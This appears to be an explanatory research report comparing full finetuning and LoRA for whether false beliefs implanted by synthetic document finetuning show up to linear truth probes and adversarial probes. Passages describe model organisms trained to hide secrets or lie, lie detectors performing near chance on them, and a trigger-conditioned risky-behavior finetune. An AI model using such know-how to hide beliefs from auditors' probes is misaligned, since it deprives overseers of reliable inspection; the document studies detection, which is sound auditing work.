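# How the finetuning method affects whether learned beliefs can be detected with activation probes

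## What does it mean to detect a learned belief in a model's activations?

A large language model learns facts from the text it is trained on, and further training can add to those facts or overwrite some of them. In *Believe It or Not*, for example, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained a model to answer that cakes bake at 450°F instead of the usual 350°F. An activation probe is a small classifier that uses the numbers a model computes while processing a sentence to estimate whether the model treats the sentence as true. Model auditors want such a tool because a model's answers may not match the information inside it. It is unclear whether the probe's result depends on how the belief was trained in, either by training that may change every weight in the model or by training a small added component that leaves the original weights unchanged.

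### Activations, finetuning and adapters

A model takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) illustrates the next steps with the prompt "New Orleans is in". The vectors pass through many layers of computation. In each layer, attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, so the vector at "Orleans" gains information from "New". A small neural network then transforms each vector separately. The model predicts the next word, which should be "Louisiana", using only the last token's vector in the last layer.

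An activation is one of these vectors, at a given layer and token position. The two models in Azaria and Mitchell (2023), *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, each have 32 layers, and each activation has 4,096 numbers.

The layers' outputs depend on the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. During pretraining, the developer feeds the model text and adjusts the weights to make the actual next token more probable. Finetuning is further training on a smaller and more specific body of material. Full finetuning can change every weight. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small add-on, whose limited rank restricts how many independent directions the change can use. With either method, the finetuned model computes somewhat different activations from the same sentence. Activations are a probe's only input, so the finetuning method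 can affect the probe's output only by changing them.

### How a linear probe works

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the linear probe as a way to study what the middle of a neural network computes. To build one for truth, a researcher collects statements whose truth value is beyond dispute, runs each through the model, and saves the activation at one layer, usually at the final token. The most common kind, the logistic probe, turns an activation *h* into a number between 0 and 1:

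$$p = \sigma(w^\top h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here *w* holds one weight for each number in *h*, *b* is a constant, and the function σ maps any sum to a value between 0 and 1. Fitting the probe means choosing *w* and *b* so that *p* is near 1 for the true statements and near 0 for the false ones, without changing the language model. Geometrically, *w* is a direction in activation space, and the probe measures how far along that direction a sentence's activations lie.

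The researcher then tests the probe on statements it was not trained on, preferably about a different subject. The simplest score is accuracy, the share of statements that fall on the correct side of a threshold, usually 0.5. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on a fixed threshold. The curve plots the share of true statements the probe classifies as true against the share of false statements it classifies as true, as the threshold falls. The area under the curve equals the probability that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is chance level and 1 means every true statement scores higher than every false one.

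Suppose a probe gives two true statements scores of 0.9 and 0.7, and two false ones 0.8 and 0.6. At a threshold of 0.5 it labels all four as true, so its accuracy is 50%. But the true statement scores higher in three of the four possible true-false pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Azaria and Mitchell found a similar gap when they tested probes on 245 sentences that one of their models had written. Their last-layer probe had an accuracy of only 62% but an AUROC of 0.76. Their probes classified about 70% of the sentences as true, when just under half were. After they used some of the sentences to choose a better threshold, about 0.87, accuracy on the rest rose to 71%. Finetuning might also shift all the scores up or down together without changing their order, which could change the accuracy but not the AUROC.

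### The first truth probes

Interest in reading truth from activations grew quickly after Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, showed that a probe could do it without any labels. Their method takes a yes-no question and writes it out twice, once with the answer "Yes" (*x*⁺) and once with "No" (*x*⁻). Exactly one of the two is true. The probe therefore looks for a direction that keeps the following quantity small, on average, over many questions:

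$$\left[p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\right]^2 + \min\{p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\}^2$$

The first term requires the two probabilities to add up to 1, and the second rules out answering 0.5 to everything. Averaged over five models and ten datasets, this probe answered 71.2% of questions correctly, compared with 67.2% for the models' own calibrated answers and 83.7% for a logistic probe trained with labels. A more informative experiment put several wrongly answered questions before the real one. For one model, UnifiedQA, the accuracy of the outputs fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. A lot of later work builds on this gap between what a model outputs and what its activations contain.

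Azaria and Mitchell trained a small neural network, rather than a linear probe, to classify labeled sentences as true or false from a model's activations. Their dataset had 6,084 sentences on six topics, and they trained on five topics at a time and tested on the sixth. Using the best layer for each model, average accuracy was 71% for OPT-6.7b and 83% for LLaMA2-7b. When they instead asked OPT-6.7b directly, with a few worked examples in the prompt, its accuracy was barely better than chance.

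This result came from sentences like "Paris is the capital of France", with no negated ones like "Paris is not the capital of France". When Levinstein and Herrmann (2024) added negations, the probes' accuracy on a set of common facts dropped from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. The probes had detected something that correlated with truth in affirmative sentences but not in negated ones.

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, designed their datasets to avoid that failure. They used simple, uncontroversial facts and paired statements with their negations and opposites. In the larger LLaMA-2 models, linear probes trained only on comparisons of numbers ("x is larger than y", "x is smaller than y") labelled statements about Spanish vocabulary with over 95% accuracy. Marks and Tegmark also checked that the probes were not just measuring how probable a sentence is. For example,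 the model's most likely country after "The city of Paris is not in" is France, which makes the sentence false. Probes trained to distinguish probable from improbable text did worse than chance on datasets where the probable statements tend to be false. Adding the truth probe's direction to the activations of a false statement made the model label it true. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the best such direction closed 85% of the gap between the model's outputs for false and true statements.

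*Truth is Universal* (2024) uses the term "truth direction" for a direction along which true and false statements separate. It is less settled why a model would have one. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) offer one possible explanation. If true statements tend to appear near other true statements, then telling true from false helps a model predict what follows. Their one-layer toy model memorized individual facts within a few steps but separated true from false linearly only much later. Finetuning starts from a model that already has a truth direction, so it need not involve the same delay.

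### What counts as a belief

In this report, a claim counts as a model's belief to the degree that the model uses it, defends it and represents it as true. This working definition doesn't imply consciousness, and none of these experiments settles whether a model really believes anything. The definition follows Slocum and colleagues, who test each part separately. For the claim about cake temperature, they test use by asking the model to write code for a smart oven or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, without stating the claim. They test defense by having a second model argue against the claim over four turns of conversation, and they test representation with probes. An implanted belief is a claim that researchers have trained a model to treat as true in this way, often by synthetic document finetuning, which means training on many machine-written documents written as if the claim were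 true.

A model can show some parts of belief without the others. One of their models, trained to hold that gravity follows an inverse cube law, applied the law when solving physics problems but identified it as the error when asked to criticize a text that contained it. Prompting shows the split more clearly. If a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) presents a false claim persuasively enough, a truth probe will usually classify the claim as true, but much of the apparent belief disappears when the same model is told to answer from first principles. A probe alone may therefore be unable to distinguish a claim the model has just read in its instructions from one it holds firmly.

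Herrmann and Levinstein set four conditions for a belief-like representation: it should be accurate on facts the model can be expected to know, coherent across negation and rephrasing, uniform across subjects, and used by the model in producing its output. Good probe scores on a test set are mainly evidence of accuracy. They don't show that the probe detects truth, because other properties, such as "commonly believed" and "easily verifiable", coincide with truth on any set of settled facts. Marks and Tegmark concede that their own data cannot distinguish these properties from truth. The accuracy condition can still apply in studies of false beliefs if the method is first validated on things the model gets right and then used on claims it may have wrong.

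Researchers test detectors on model organisms, which are models trained to have a known unusual property, such as a secret they deny having. It can also be unclear what these models believe. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) point out that a model finetuned to claim the sky is green might still represent it as blue, might now believe it is green, or might only have learned to give that answer when asked. They surveyed seven families of published model organisms and found limited evidence that most of them hold the beliefs researchers ascribe to them. They then trained 13 of their own, in which the hidden belief shows in the reasoning the model writes before it answers. Detectors that rely on activations or output probabilities had a median balanced accuracy (the average of the hit rates on lies and on honest answers) of 0.81 to 0.85 when a prompt told the original models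 to lie, but 0.50 to 0.65 on the trained organisms.

These were lie detectors, not truth probes for an implanted fact, so the numbers do not carry over. The circularity described in that work still applies to truth probes. Showing that a detector has missed a belief requires independent proof that the model holds the belief, and obtaining that proof is itself a form of detection.

### Three senses of "detectable"

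Even with a definition of belief in hand, "the belief is detectable" can mean at least three things.

Detecting a learned belief may mean that a truth probe classifies the implanted claim as true. The researcher trains the probe on ordinary facts, then applies it to the implanted claim and the true claim it contradicts. If the probe classifies an implanted baking temperature of 450°F as true and the correct 350°F as false, that error is evidence that the model has learned the implanted belief.

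Detecting a learned belief may mean that a probe can distinguish it from genuine knowledge. Slocum and colleagues test this with what they call an adversarial probe, a truth probe whose training data include implanted facts, so that it can use any difference between those facts and what the model learned in pretraining. They caution that "distinguishability does not necessarily imply disbelief", since the model's training documents may have had an unusual style that left its own trace in the activations.

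Detecting a learned belief may also mean recovering the topic of the training by running the same text through the finetuned and original models and subtracting one model's activations from the other's. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that this works for narrowly finetuned models. The method is useful to an auditor who has no particular claim in mind. However, it requires a copy of the original model, and knowing that a model was trained on baking does not reveal what it now believes about baking.

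Depth, in this sense, includes resembling genuine knowledge in the model's activations. If one finetuning method planted beliefs more deeply than another, those beliefs should therefore be easier to detect with the truth probe and harder to detect with the adversarial probe.

### An example in two dimensions

Suppose activations had two coordinates instead of thousands. Genuine truths lie around (2, 0), with some spread along the first coordinate, *x*, and ordinary falsehoods lie around (−2, 0). The truth probe uses only *x* and outputs σ(*x*). The false claim that cakes bake at 450°F is at (−2, 0) before training and at (1.5, 3) after.

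The truth probe's output for the claim rises from 0.12 to 0.82. By that test the implant has worked.

Now suppose other false claims from the same training run have also landed near (1.5, 3), and a researcher fits an adversarial probe with those claims labelled false. One probe that separates these from true claims is σ(*x* − *y*). A true claim at (2, 0) scores 0.88. The cake claim scores 0.18, so this probe marks it as false, even though its activation is the same one the first probe scored.

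The third test subtracts the old position from the new one, which gives (3.5, 3), a shift of about 4.6 units. A sentence about the tides that stays at (2, 0) in both models has a shift of zero. If enough sentences are run through both models, the large shifts will cluster on sentences about oven temperatures, which reveals the topic without a truth probe.

A more plausible false claim might also start at (−2, 0) but end at (1.5, 0.1), among the true claims. The table lists it with the cake claim.

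| Test | Genuine truth at (2, 0) | Cake claim at (1.5, 3) | More plausible claim at (1.5, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth probe | 0.88, true | 0.82, true | 0.82, true |
| Adversarial probe | 0.88, true | 0.18, false | 0.80, true |
| Shift from the original model | none | (3.5, 3) | (3.5, 0.1) |

The adversarial probe no longer catches the more plausible claim, though the comparison with the original model still shows a large shift.

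The second coordinate in the example could be a trace of the model's older knowledge that the claim is false, or a mark that the training run left on everything it taught. Implanting a true fact in the same run would help to decide between the two. If the true fact ended up at (2, 3), the adversarial probe would score it at 0.27 and wrongly call it false, which would suggest that the second coordinate is a mark of the training run. The example assumes that the first coordinate still stands for truth after finetuning. A real training run can change the directions themselves as well as the positions of sentences along them, and how much the directions change may depend on which weights were trained.

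## How do full finetuning and low-rank adapters change a model differently?

Nearly all of a language model's weights are in large matrices, and each layer multiplies activations by several of them in turn. Full finetuning can add any matrix of the right size to an original one, while LoRA can add only the product of two thin matrices. This restriction applies to weights, but a probe reads activations. Algebra can be used to work out how the restriction limits changes in activations, and it rules out fewer of them than one might expect.

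### The LoRA update

Let *W*₀ be an original weight matrix with *m* rows and *n* columns. Full finetuning turns it into *W*₀ + Δ*W*, where training can adjust all *mn* numbers in Δ*W*. LoRA turns it into

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

Here *r* is the rank, *B* has *m* rows and *r* columns, *A* has *r* rows and *n* columns, and α is a scaling constant that the researcher chooses in advance. *B* starts as all zeros and *A* as random numbers, so the adapter adds nothing at first. Training then adjusts only *A* and *B*.

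For an *m* by *n* matrix, a rank-*r* adapter has *mr* + *rn* numbers to train. If the matrix is 4,096 by 4,096, full finetuning trains 16,777,216 numbers, while LoRA trains 524,288 (3.1% as many) at rank 64 and 8,192 at rank 1. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman, Portes and colleagues, 2024) reports that most LoRA studies use ranks between 8 and 64. Researchers at first attached adapters to only some of the attention matrices. It is now standard to attach them to every matrix in the attention part of a layer and in the feedforward network, the small neural network that comes after it.

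### From the weights to a probe's score

Suppose the matrix receives an input vector *x*. Its output used to be *W*₀*x*, and the adapter adds (α/*r*)*BAx*. If *a*ᵢ is the *i*-th row of *A* and *b*ᵢ is the *i*-th column of *B*, the added part is

$$\Delta y = \frac{\alpha}{r}\sum_{i=1}^{r}(a_i\cdot x)\,b_i$$

Each term adds *b*ᵢ in proportion to how far the input points along *a*ᵢ. The change is a mixture of the same *r* vectors for every sentence, so at this point in the model it can use at most *r* independent directions out of 4,096. If an input is perpendicular to every row of *A*, the adapter adds nothing.

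A linear probe with direction *w*, applied to this output, has its score (before the function σ) change by

$$w\cdot\Delta y = \frac{\alpha}{r}\sum_{i=1}^{r}(a_i\cdot x)(w\cdot b_i)$$

A component of the adapter therefore affects the probe's score only if the sentence activates it and the change it makes points partly along the probe's direction, *w*. Even a large change perpendicular to *w* does not affect the score.

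Under full finetuning, the probe's score changes by *w*·(Δ*W x*), which equals (Δ*W*ᵀ*w*)·*x*, the dot product of *x* with a fixed vector. A rank-1 update with Δ*W*ᵀ*w* as its row and *w*/|*w*|² as its column produces the same change for every input. So if the probe is frozen, meaning it was fitted on the original model and applied unchanged, a rank-1 adapter can cause any shift in its score at this matrix's output that full finetuning can. Rank matters when a researcher fits a new probe on the finetuned model, because that probe can use any direction in which the activations have moved, and the number of such directions depends on the rank.

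The limit of *r* directions also applies only at the output of the adapted matrix. Later steps are not linear, because the feedforward network lets some values through and suppresses others, and attention mixes tokens in proportions that depend on the text. The same small change can therefore have different effects in different sentences, and over many sentences those effects can span far more than *r* directions.

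Adapting many layers has a similar result. For example, a model might have 32 layers and activations of 4,096 numbers. In each layer, two matrices add their output directly to the vector that the next layers receive. With rank-64 adapters on both matrices, the direct additions alone could cover all 4,096 directions (2 × 32 × 64).

In practice, the part of the change that matters may be much smaller. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) used LoRA to raise Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on a task about months of the year from 36.3% to 71.9%. Copying a small subspace of the finetuned model's activations into the original model recovered most of that gain.

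### Two updates of equal size

A common measure of an update's total size is its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Consider two updates to a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, both with a Frobenius norm of 1, and inputs of length 1.

One update has rank 1 and equals *uv*ᵀ, where *u* and *v* are vectors of length 1, so it moves an input *x* by (*v*·*x*)*u*. If *x* also has length 1, it moves by 1 when it points along *v*. A random *x* in 4096 dimensions typically moves by only about 1/√4096 = 1/64, because it overlaps little with *v*.

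The other update has the same strength, 1/64, in each of 4,096 perpendicular directions. Its norm is also 1, because 4,096 × (1/64)² = 1. It moves every input by 1/64 of the input's length.

| | Rank-1 update | Evenly spread update |
|---|---|---|
| Strength in its strongest direction | 1 | 1/64 |
| Movement of an input along *v* | 1 | 1/64 |
| Movement of a typical random input | about 1/64 | 1/64 |
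| Largest possible change in the score of a probe with \|*w*\| = 1 | 1 | 1/64 |

The two updates are about equally visible on random inputs, but the rank-1 update is 64 times more visible on the inputs it responds to. A low-rank change therefore isn't necessarily small or hidden. How easily an auditor detects it can depend heavily on whether the test sentences activate it.

The comparison above assumes that both updates are the same size. In reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards for its answers, *What Broke & Why* (2026) found that LoRA moved the weights about one-seventh as far as full finetuning. LoRA also left unchanged the embedding matrix, which converts tokens into vectors, and the output matrix, which converts vectors into predictions. If the rank-1 update above had a norm of 1/7, an input along *v* would still move about nine times as far as under the spread update,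 but a random input would move a distance of only about 1/448.

### Intruder dimensions

Real updates fall between these two extremes. Researchers can examine them with the singular value decomposition, which splits any matrix into input directions, each paired with an output direction and a strength called the singular value. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2024) compares the ten strongest output directions of each finetuned matrix with all the directions of the original matrix, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for parallel vectors and 0 for perpendicular ones. The paper calls a direction an intruder dimension if its similarity to every original direction is below a chosen threshold.

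In LLaMA2-7B, intruder dimensions appeared after LoRA at ranks up to 256. Fully finetuned models almost never had any among their ten strongest directions, and neither did a LoRA model of rank 2,048 trained on mathematics. Full finetuning mostly made small adjustments to directions that were already strong. In models trained on code, however, the two methods produced similar numbers of intruder dimensions when the comparison extended beyond the ten strongest directions. The learning rate and the scaling constant α also affected how many appeared.

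*The Intruder Threshold* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) offers an explanation based on how strong a new direction must be to stand out from those the matrix already has. Xie and Alanwar calculate this threshold for each layer from the original weights. In the example above, if the threshold were 0.5, the rank-1 update would cross it easily, while no single direction of the spread update would come close. They argue that full finetuning stays under the threshold because its update is spread out in this way. Across 18 adapters, their formula placed the threshold within a factor of two of the measured value in 82% of cases. Giving every layer its adapter's median threshold did about as well, but that requires measuring the thresholds first and can't distinguish one layer from another. Their formula separated layers with intruders from layers without them with an average AUROC of 0.89.

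At rank 256, intruders appeared in none of the layers in OLMo-2, 8% to 17% of the layers in Qwen and Llama, and 91% of the layers in Mistral. An auditor therefore can't assume that every LoRA model has them.

Intruder dimensions affect behavior. Shuttleworth and colleagues took a LLaMA2-7B model trained on mathematics at rank 256 and reduced the strongest intruder in each matrix to 30% of its strength. This lowered test accuracy by only 0.1%, but removed a third of the model's forgetting, which is the damage that finetuning had done to its predictions on ordinary text. Fully finetuned models forget too, and usually more, so intruders can't be the only cause.

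An intruder dimension can be a mixture of the original model's directions, so finding one doesn't show that a belief implanted with LoRA lies along a foreign direction that a probe could easily pick out. In 4,096 dimensions, a vector that mixes all the original directions equally has a cosine similarity of only 1/64 with each of them, so it would count as an intruder. The model's truth direction could itself be such a mixture. An adapter that strengthened it would then create an intruder dimension while making the implanted claim look more like genuine knowledge.

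Some evidence from activations suggests that low-rank adapters introduce directions unfamiliar to the original model. *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* (2026) used sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations down into a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. The features in the adapters' contributions aligned only weakly with those of the original model. But this compares an adapter with the model it was added to, and full finetuning might produce features that align just as weakly.

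### How many directions full finetuning uses

A useful summary of how widely an update spreads is its effective rank. The usual definition divides each singular value by their sum, giving shares *p*ᵢ, and computes

$$\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big)$$

The rank-1 update above has an effective rank of 1, and the evenly spread update has an effective rank of 4,096. Shuttleworth and colleagues found that full finetuning consistently produced updates with an effective rank above 400 in RoBERTa-base, a small language model whose matrices have a rank of at most 768. Biderman and colleagues report that full updates in LLaMA2-7B have 10 to 100 times the rank of a typical adapter.

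*Procedural Knowledge Is Not Low-Rank* (Dennis, Shabahang et al., 2026) measured the effective rank of full finetuning updates in models that learned to follow multistep customer service procedures. In a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on 1,912 travel-booking conversations, the update had a mean effective rank of 888. The best rank-128 approximation captured 42.5% of the update's energy (its squared Frobenius norm). In 8-billion-parameter models trained on two other procedures, the mean effective ranks were 761 and 1,026.

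These updates are still far from evenly spread. In one type of feedforward matrix in the 3-billion-parameter model, the strongest 16 of 2,048 directions held 13.9% of the energy, compared with 0.8% under an even spread. A full update can therefore have a high effective rank and still contain a few much stronger directions that a probe might detect.

It's also unclear how much of the high-rank remainder is useful. The 42.5% figure only limits how closely a rank-128 adapter could copy that particular update. A different rank-128 update might still teach the same procedure well, because many different changes to the weights can produce the same behavior.

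### The debate over how much LoRA can learn

If a model learns less from the same documents with LoRA than with full finetuning, a weaker probe reading after LoRA might only mean that the model hasn't fully learned the belief. Researchers disagree about when models learn less with LoRA.

Biderman and colleagues trained LLaMA2-7B on code and mathematics, using both full finetuning and LoRA. When they continued pretraining on up to 20 billion tokens of code, the fully finetuned model solved 26.3% of programming problems, and the best LoRA model, at rank 256, solved 22.4%. When they trained on a much smaller set of programming questions and answers, LoRA at rank 256 matched full finetuning (49.8% against 49.7%), though lower ranks did worse. LoRA generally preserved more of the model's other abilities. After the question-and-answer training, the average score on three tests of reasoning and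 general knowledge was 0.414 with full finetuning and 0.509 with LoRA at rank 64.

Dennis and colleagues found a much larger gap, which they attribute to rank. On travel booking, full finetuning scored 4.11 out of 5 from a language-model judge for carrying out the procedure correctly, while LoRA scored between 2.10 and 2.54 at ranks from 16 to 128. Full finetuning also scored higher with a different judge, but the gap was smaller, with 4.32 against 3.10 to 3.69.

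*LoRA Without Regret* (Thinking Machines, 2025) reached a more favorable conclusion about LoRA. Thinking Machines trained Llama and Qwen models at ranks from 1 to 512, tuning the learning rate for each condition. LoRA learned as well as full finetuning on typical instruction and reasoning datasets, as long as the adapter covered all the layers and had enough capacity for the data. Learning slowed once the data exceeded that capacity, and LoRA did worse with large batches, whatever the rank. In reinforcement learning, even rank 1 was enough to match full finetuning. *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals* (2025) similarly found that a rank-1 adapter recovered 73% to 90% of full finetuning's performance when a 32-billion-parameter model was trained to reason.

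The conflict with the travel-booking result may come partly from training settings. The LoRA score there fell from 2.54 to 2.10 as the rank rose from 32 to 128, and low rank alone can't explain that drop. Dennis and colleagues suggest that higher ranks overfit to surface patterns. The learning rate may also have been too high at rank 128. Dennis and colleagues used one learning rate throughout and raised α in proportion to the rank, while Thinking Machines kept α fixed, which makes the best learning rate almost independent of rank.

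However, Thinking Machines measured success in supervised training by how well the models predicted text. In the travel-booking study, the rank-32 adapter predicted unseen conversations better than the fully finetuned model did, but followed the procedure less well. Equal prediction loss is therefore weak evidence that two models have learned the same thing, and even weaker evidence that their activations match.

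The experiments most relevant to implanted beliefs involve factual claims. In *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory*, Back, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained adapters with ranks from 2 to 1,024 on false statements such as "Paris is in Italy". Adapters with higher ranks stored more statements. At any fixed rank, performance dropped as the number of statements grew, and adapters with low ranks reached their limit with fewer statements.

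A single false belief should fit well within these limits. Thinking Machines cites an estimate that networks can store about 2 bits per parameter, and a rank-1 adapter for Llama-3.1-8B has about 3 million parameters, so it could hold roughly 6 million bits. Storing the claim that cakes bake at 450°F takes very few bits. However, the documents that implant a belief also contain names, invented details and a style of writing, and finetuning trains the model to predict all of it. A low-rank adapter might use its limited capacity mainly for what the documents have in common, including the false claim, while full finetuning memorizes more of the rest. These capacity experiments don't test that possibility.

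### Finetunes that amount to one added vector

An adapter may also use far fewer directions than its rank allows. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) finetuned Gemma 3 12B on tasks that require inferring something the training data never state. In one task, they trained the model to always choose the risky option, or always the safe one, in a series of scenarios, then tested whether it could describe itself as risky or cautious. In others, the model had to identify a city from its distances to other cities, or a mathematical function from its inputs and outputs.

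One experiment put a rank-64 adapter on a single feedforward matrix in one layer and recorded the vector it added at 40 token positions, half from a training example and half from an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. The vectors nearly all lay along the same line, with cosine similarities close to 1 in absolute value. The adapter was in effect using one direction, although its rank allowed 64.

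Wang and colleagues then replaced the adapter with a fixed vector along that line, which reproduced some of the learned behavior, but less reliably. A fixed vector trained from scratch did as well as the adapter or better on the tasks that LoRA had learned. For the function and city tasks, they added this vector only at the code name for the function or city.

In the formula for Δ*y*, *Ax* is nearly the same for every token if the activations for most text share a large component and the rows of *A* align with it. The adapter then adds nearly the same vector at every token. A full finetuning update could also contain a component with this effect.

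The consequences for a truth probe are easy to work out. If finetuning adds the same vector *c* to every activation at some layer, the score of every statement changes by the same amount:

$$w\cdot(h+c)+b = (w\cdot h+b) + w\cdot c$$

Suppose the claim that cakes bake at 450°F scores −2 before σ is applied, and the claim that they bake at 350°F scores 2. If finetuning adds a constant vector *c* and *w*·*c* is 3, the scores become 1 and 5. The probe now classifies both claims as true, but the correct one still scores higher. A constant vector can't reverse their order at that layer, so the AUROC stays the same. An auditor who compared the finetuned and original models would see the shift on any text.

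Later layers can turn a constant shift in activations into an effect that depends on the input. Wang and colleagues trained a model to take risks only when a trigger appeared in its prompt. Adding the same vector at the final token, whether or not the trigger was present, was enough to produce this conditional behavior on new examples of the same kind. They have preliminary evidence that attention was responsible. A probe several layers later might therefore rate an implanted claim above the true one, even though the adapter itself shifted both equally.

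It isn't clear how far this account extends. It seems to fit broad traits like caution best, because they can apply to any text, whereas a specific false fact has to change the scores of some claims and not others. In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025), trained vectors brought models close to the performance of full finetuning on mathematics, and LoRA closed most of the remaining gap. Added vectors can therefore achieve much of what full finetuning achieves, but we can't tell from performance scores whether full finetuning itself works by adding such vectors.

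### Competing predictions for probes

These findings support several predictions, and some of them conflict.

| Prediction | Reason | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| An adversarial probe separates LoRA-implanted beliefs from genuine knowledge more easily | LoRA concentrates its change in a few strong directions, some of them new | Weights compared under both methods; activations examined for LoRA |
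| LoRA leaves a more uniform shift on unrelated text | Some adapters add nearly the same vector everywhere | Activations, for single-layer LoRA in one model |
| A frozen truth probe stays more accurate after LoRA | LoRA often changes the weights less and causes less forgetting | Weights and behavior |
| The two methods give similar readings | A rank-1 update can match a full update's effect on one probe, and both methods often learn equally well | Algebra and training results |

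Thinking Machines gives another reason to expect similar results. During a small amount of finetuning, how training on one example changes the model's prediction for another depends on how closely the two examples' gradients align. A gradient is the list of weight changes that would most quickly improve a prediction. When adapters cover all the layers, this alignment is approximately the same as in full finetuning, so the two methods should learn much the same thing at first. However, this argument is only about predictions, and two models can make the same predictions from different activations.

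The prediction about adversarial probes depends on how full finetuning stores the belief. If it stores the belief in one strong direction and also makes hundreds of weak, unrelated changes, the update would have a high effective rank, but a probe could detect the belief as easily as after LoRA. If it instead spreads the belief itself over hundreds of directions, each with a small effect, the probe would need many more examples to find the pattern. A singular value decomposition of the weights can't distinguish these cases, because it measures the size of each change but doesn't identify which changes carry the belief. Distinguishing them requires activations from models that learned the same claim through each method.

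## What do truth probes find after a false fact has been implanted?

Testing these predictions requires models with known false beliefs, which researchers usually create with synthetic document finetuning (SDF). The most detailed probe experiments on such models used LoRA. In those experiments, truth probes trained on ordinary facts classified most implanted falsehoods as true. Adversarial probes detected most of the falsehoods but missed the most plausible ones.

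### How synthetic document finetuning works

*Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning* (Wang, Griffin et al., 2025) presented SDF as a general way to change what a model believes. The process starts with a detailed description of a world in which the false claim is true. The detail matters because the claim can affect other facts. For example, if gravity followed an inverse cube law, the length of the year might change, and the description can specify whether it does.

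A language model then reduces the description to a list of key facts. For each one, it lists the kinds of document that might mention the fact online, plans several specific documents of each kind, and writes them. It critiques and revises all the documents to make them more realistic and consistent. Finally, the researchers finetune the target model on the documents as if they were more pretraining text.

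Wang and colleagues used 40,000 documents for most of their experiments with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They first reported that the revision step made a large difference, but later found a bug that had made the first drafts inconsistent. After they fixed it, revision helped only modestly. They don't say in the main text whether they used LoRA or full finetuning.

Slocum and colleagues used LoRA, usually at rank 64, to implant one fact at a time in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta. For each fact, they trained the model on 40,000 synthetic documents of about 500 tokens each, or 20 million tokens in total. They mixed in 40,000 ordinary web pages and started every synthetic document with a fixed marker that the model saw but was not trained to predict. Without these additions, the model brought up the implanted fact too often in unrelated conversations.

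The 24 false facts fall into four groups by plausibility. The first two depend on the model's knowledge cutoff, the date when its pretraining data end.

| Group | Facts | Example of a false claim |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the knowledge cutoff | 5 | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 |
| Event before the knowledge cutoff | 5 | Kansas voters narrowly removed abortion protections in August 2022 |
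| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs its own cracks by absorbing methane from the air |
| Egregious | 9 | The Berlin Wall was a Western intelligence fabrication |

The groups are rough, so Slocum and colleagues also measured plausibility by the probability that the original model gave to the false answer in a two-way choice. Across the 24 facts, this probability predicted most of their behavioral measures of success fairly well, with an *r*² near 0.6. So even when the finetuning method is the same, much of the difference between implants comes from the facts themselves. A researcher who compared LoRA on one set of facts with full finetuning on another could easily mistake a difference between the facts for a difference between the methods.

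### Testing implanted facts with an ordinary truth probe

Wang and colleagues used probes partly because their behavioral tests sometimes disagreed about whether a model held a belief. They fitted their probe on 200 pairs of correct and incorrect translations between Spanish and English, using activations from a middle layer of Claude 3.5 Haiku. The probe's direction was the average activation for true statements minus the average for false ones. The probe averaged 95% accuracy on statements about cities and comparisons of numbers.

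The probe classified many of the implanted false claims as true and many of the true claims they contradicted as false. Wang and colleagues found the same pattern in Llama 3.3 70B, using a probe trained on a different dataset.

Slocum and colleagues trained logistic probes at layer 35 of the finetuned Llama 3.3 70B, using the activation at the final token. Their 200 training examples came from a dataset of short descriptions of real things, each with a category. An example might describe a Colombian airline, offer the categories "company" and "artist", and end with one of them as the answer. It counts as true if the answer is "company" and false if it is "artist". The probes also worked well on the simple statements that Marks and Tegmark had collected.

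The researchers trained these refitted probes afresh on the finetuned model's activations, so the probes don't depend on the truth direction staying the same after finetuning.

To test an implanted fact, Slocum and colleagues used 40 questions, each with one answer that matches the implanted claim and one that matches the truth. For example, one question asks for the equation for gravitational attraction and offers an inverse square law and an inverse cube law. The probe classifies two statements per question, each made by attaching one of the answers to the question. The implanted belief rate is the share of questions for which the probe classifies the statement with the implanted answer as true and the one with the correct answer as false.

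Suppose a probe gives these outputs for four questions, with a threshold of 0.5:

| Question | Implanted claim | Original claim | Counts towards the rate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.6 | No, both score as true |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.1 | No, both score as false |
| 4 | 0.3 | 0.7 | No, both are classified correctly |

The implanted belief rate is 25%, although the implanted claim scores higher than the original on three of the four questions. Wang and colleagues also compared the scores within each pair, which would give 75% here. The two measures can therefore give very different results for the same model.

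The stricter measure has the advantage that a uniform shift at the layer the probe reads can't raise the implanted belief rate if the original claim scored higher before finetuning. A high rate then requires finetuning to affect the two claims differently.

Slocum and colleagues found high implanted belief rates after SDF for most facts, apart from the most egregious ones, though they give the rates only in a chart. AlphaEdit, which rewrites individual associations directly in a model's weights, did poorly across their tests of belief, so changing the weights is not enough by itself to make a model treat a claim as true.

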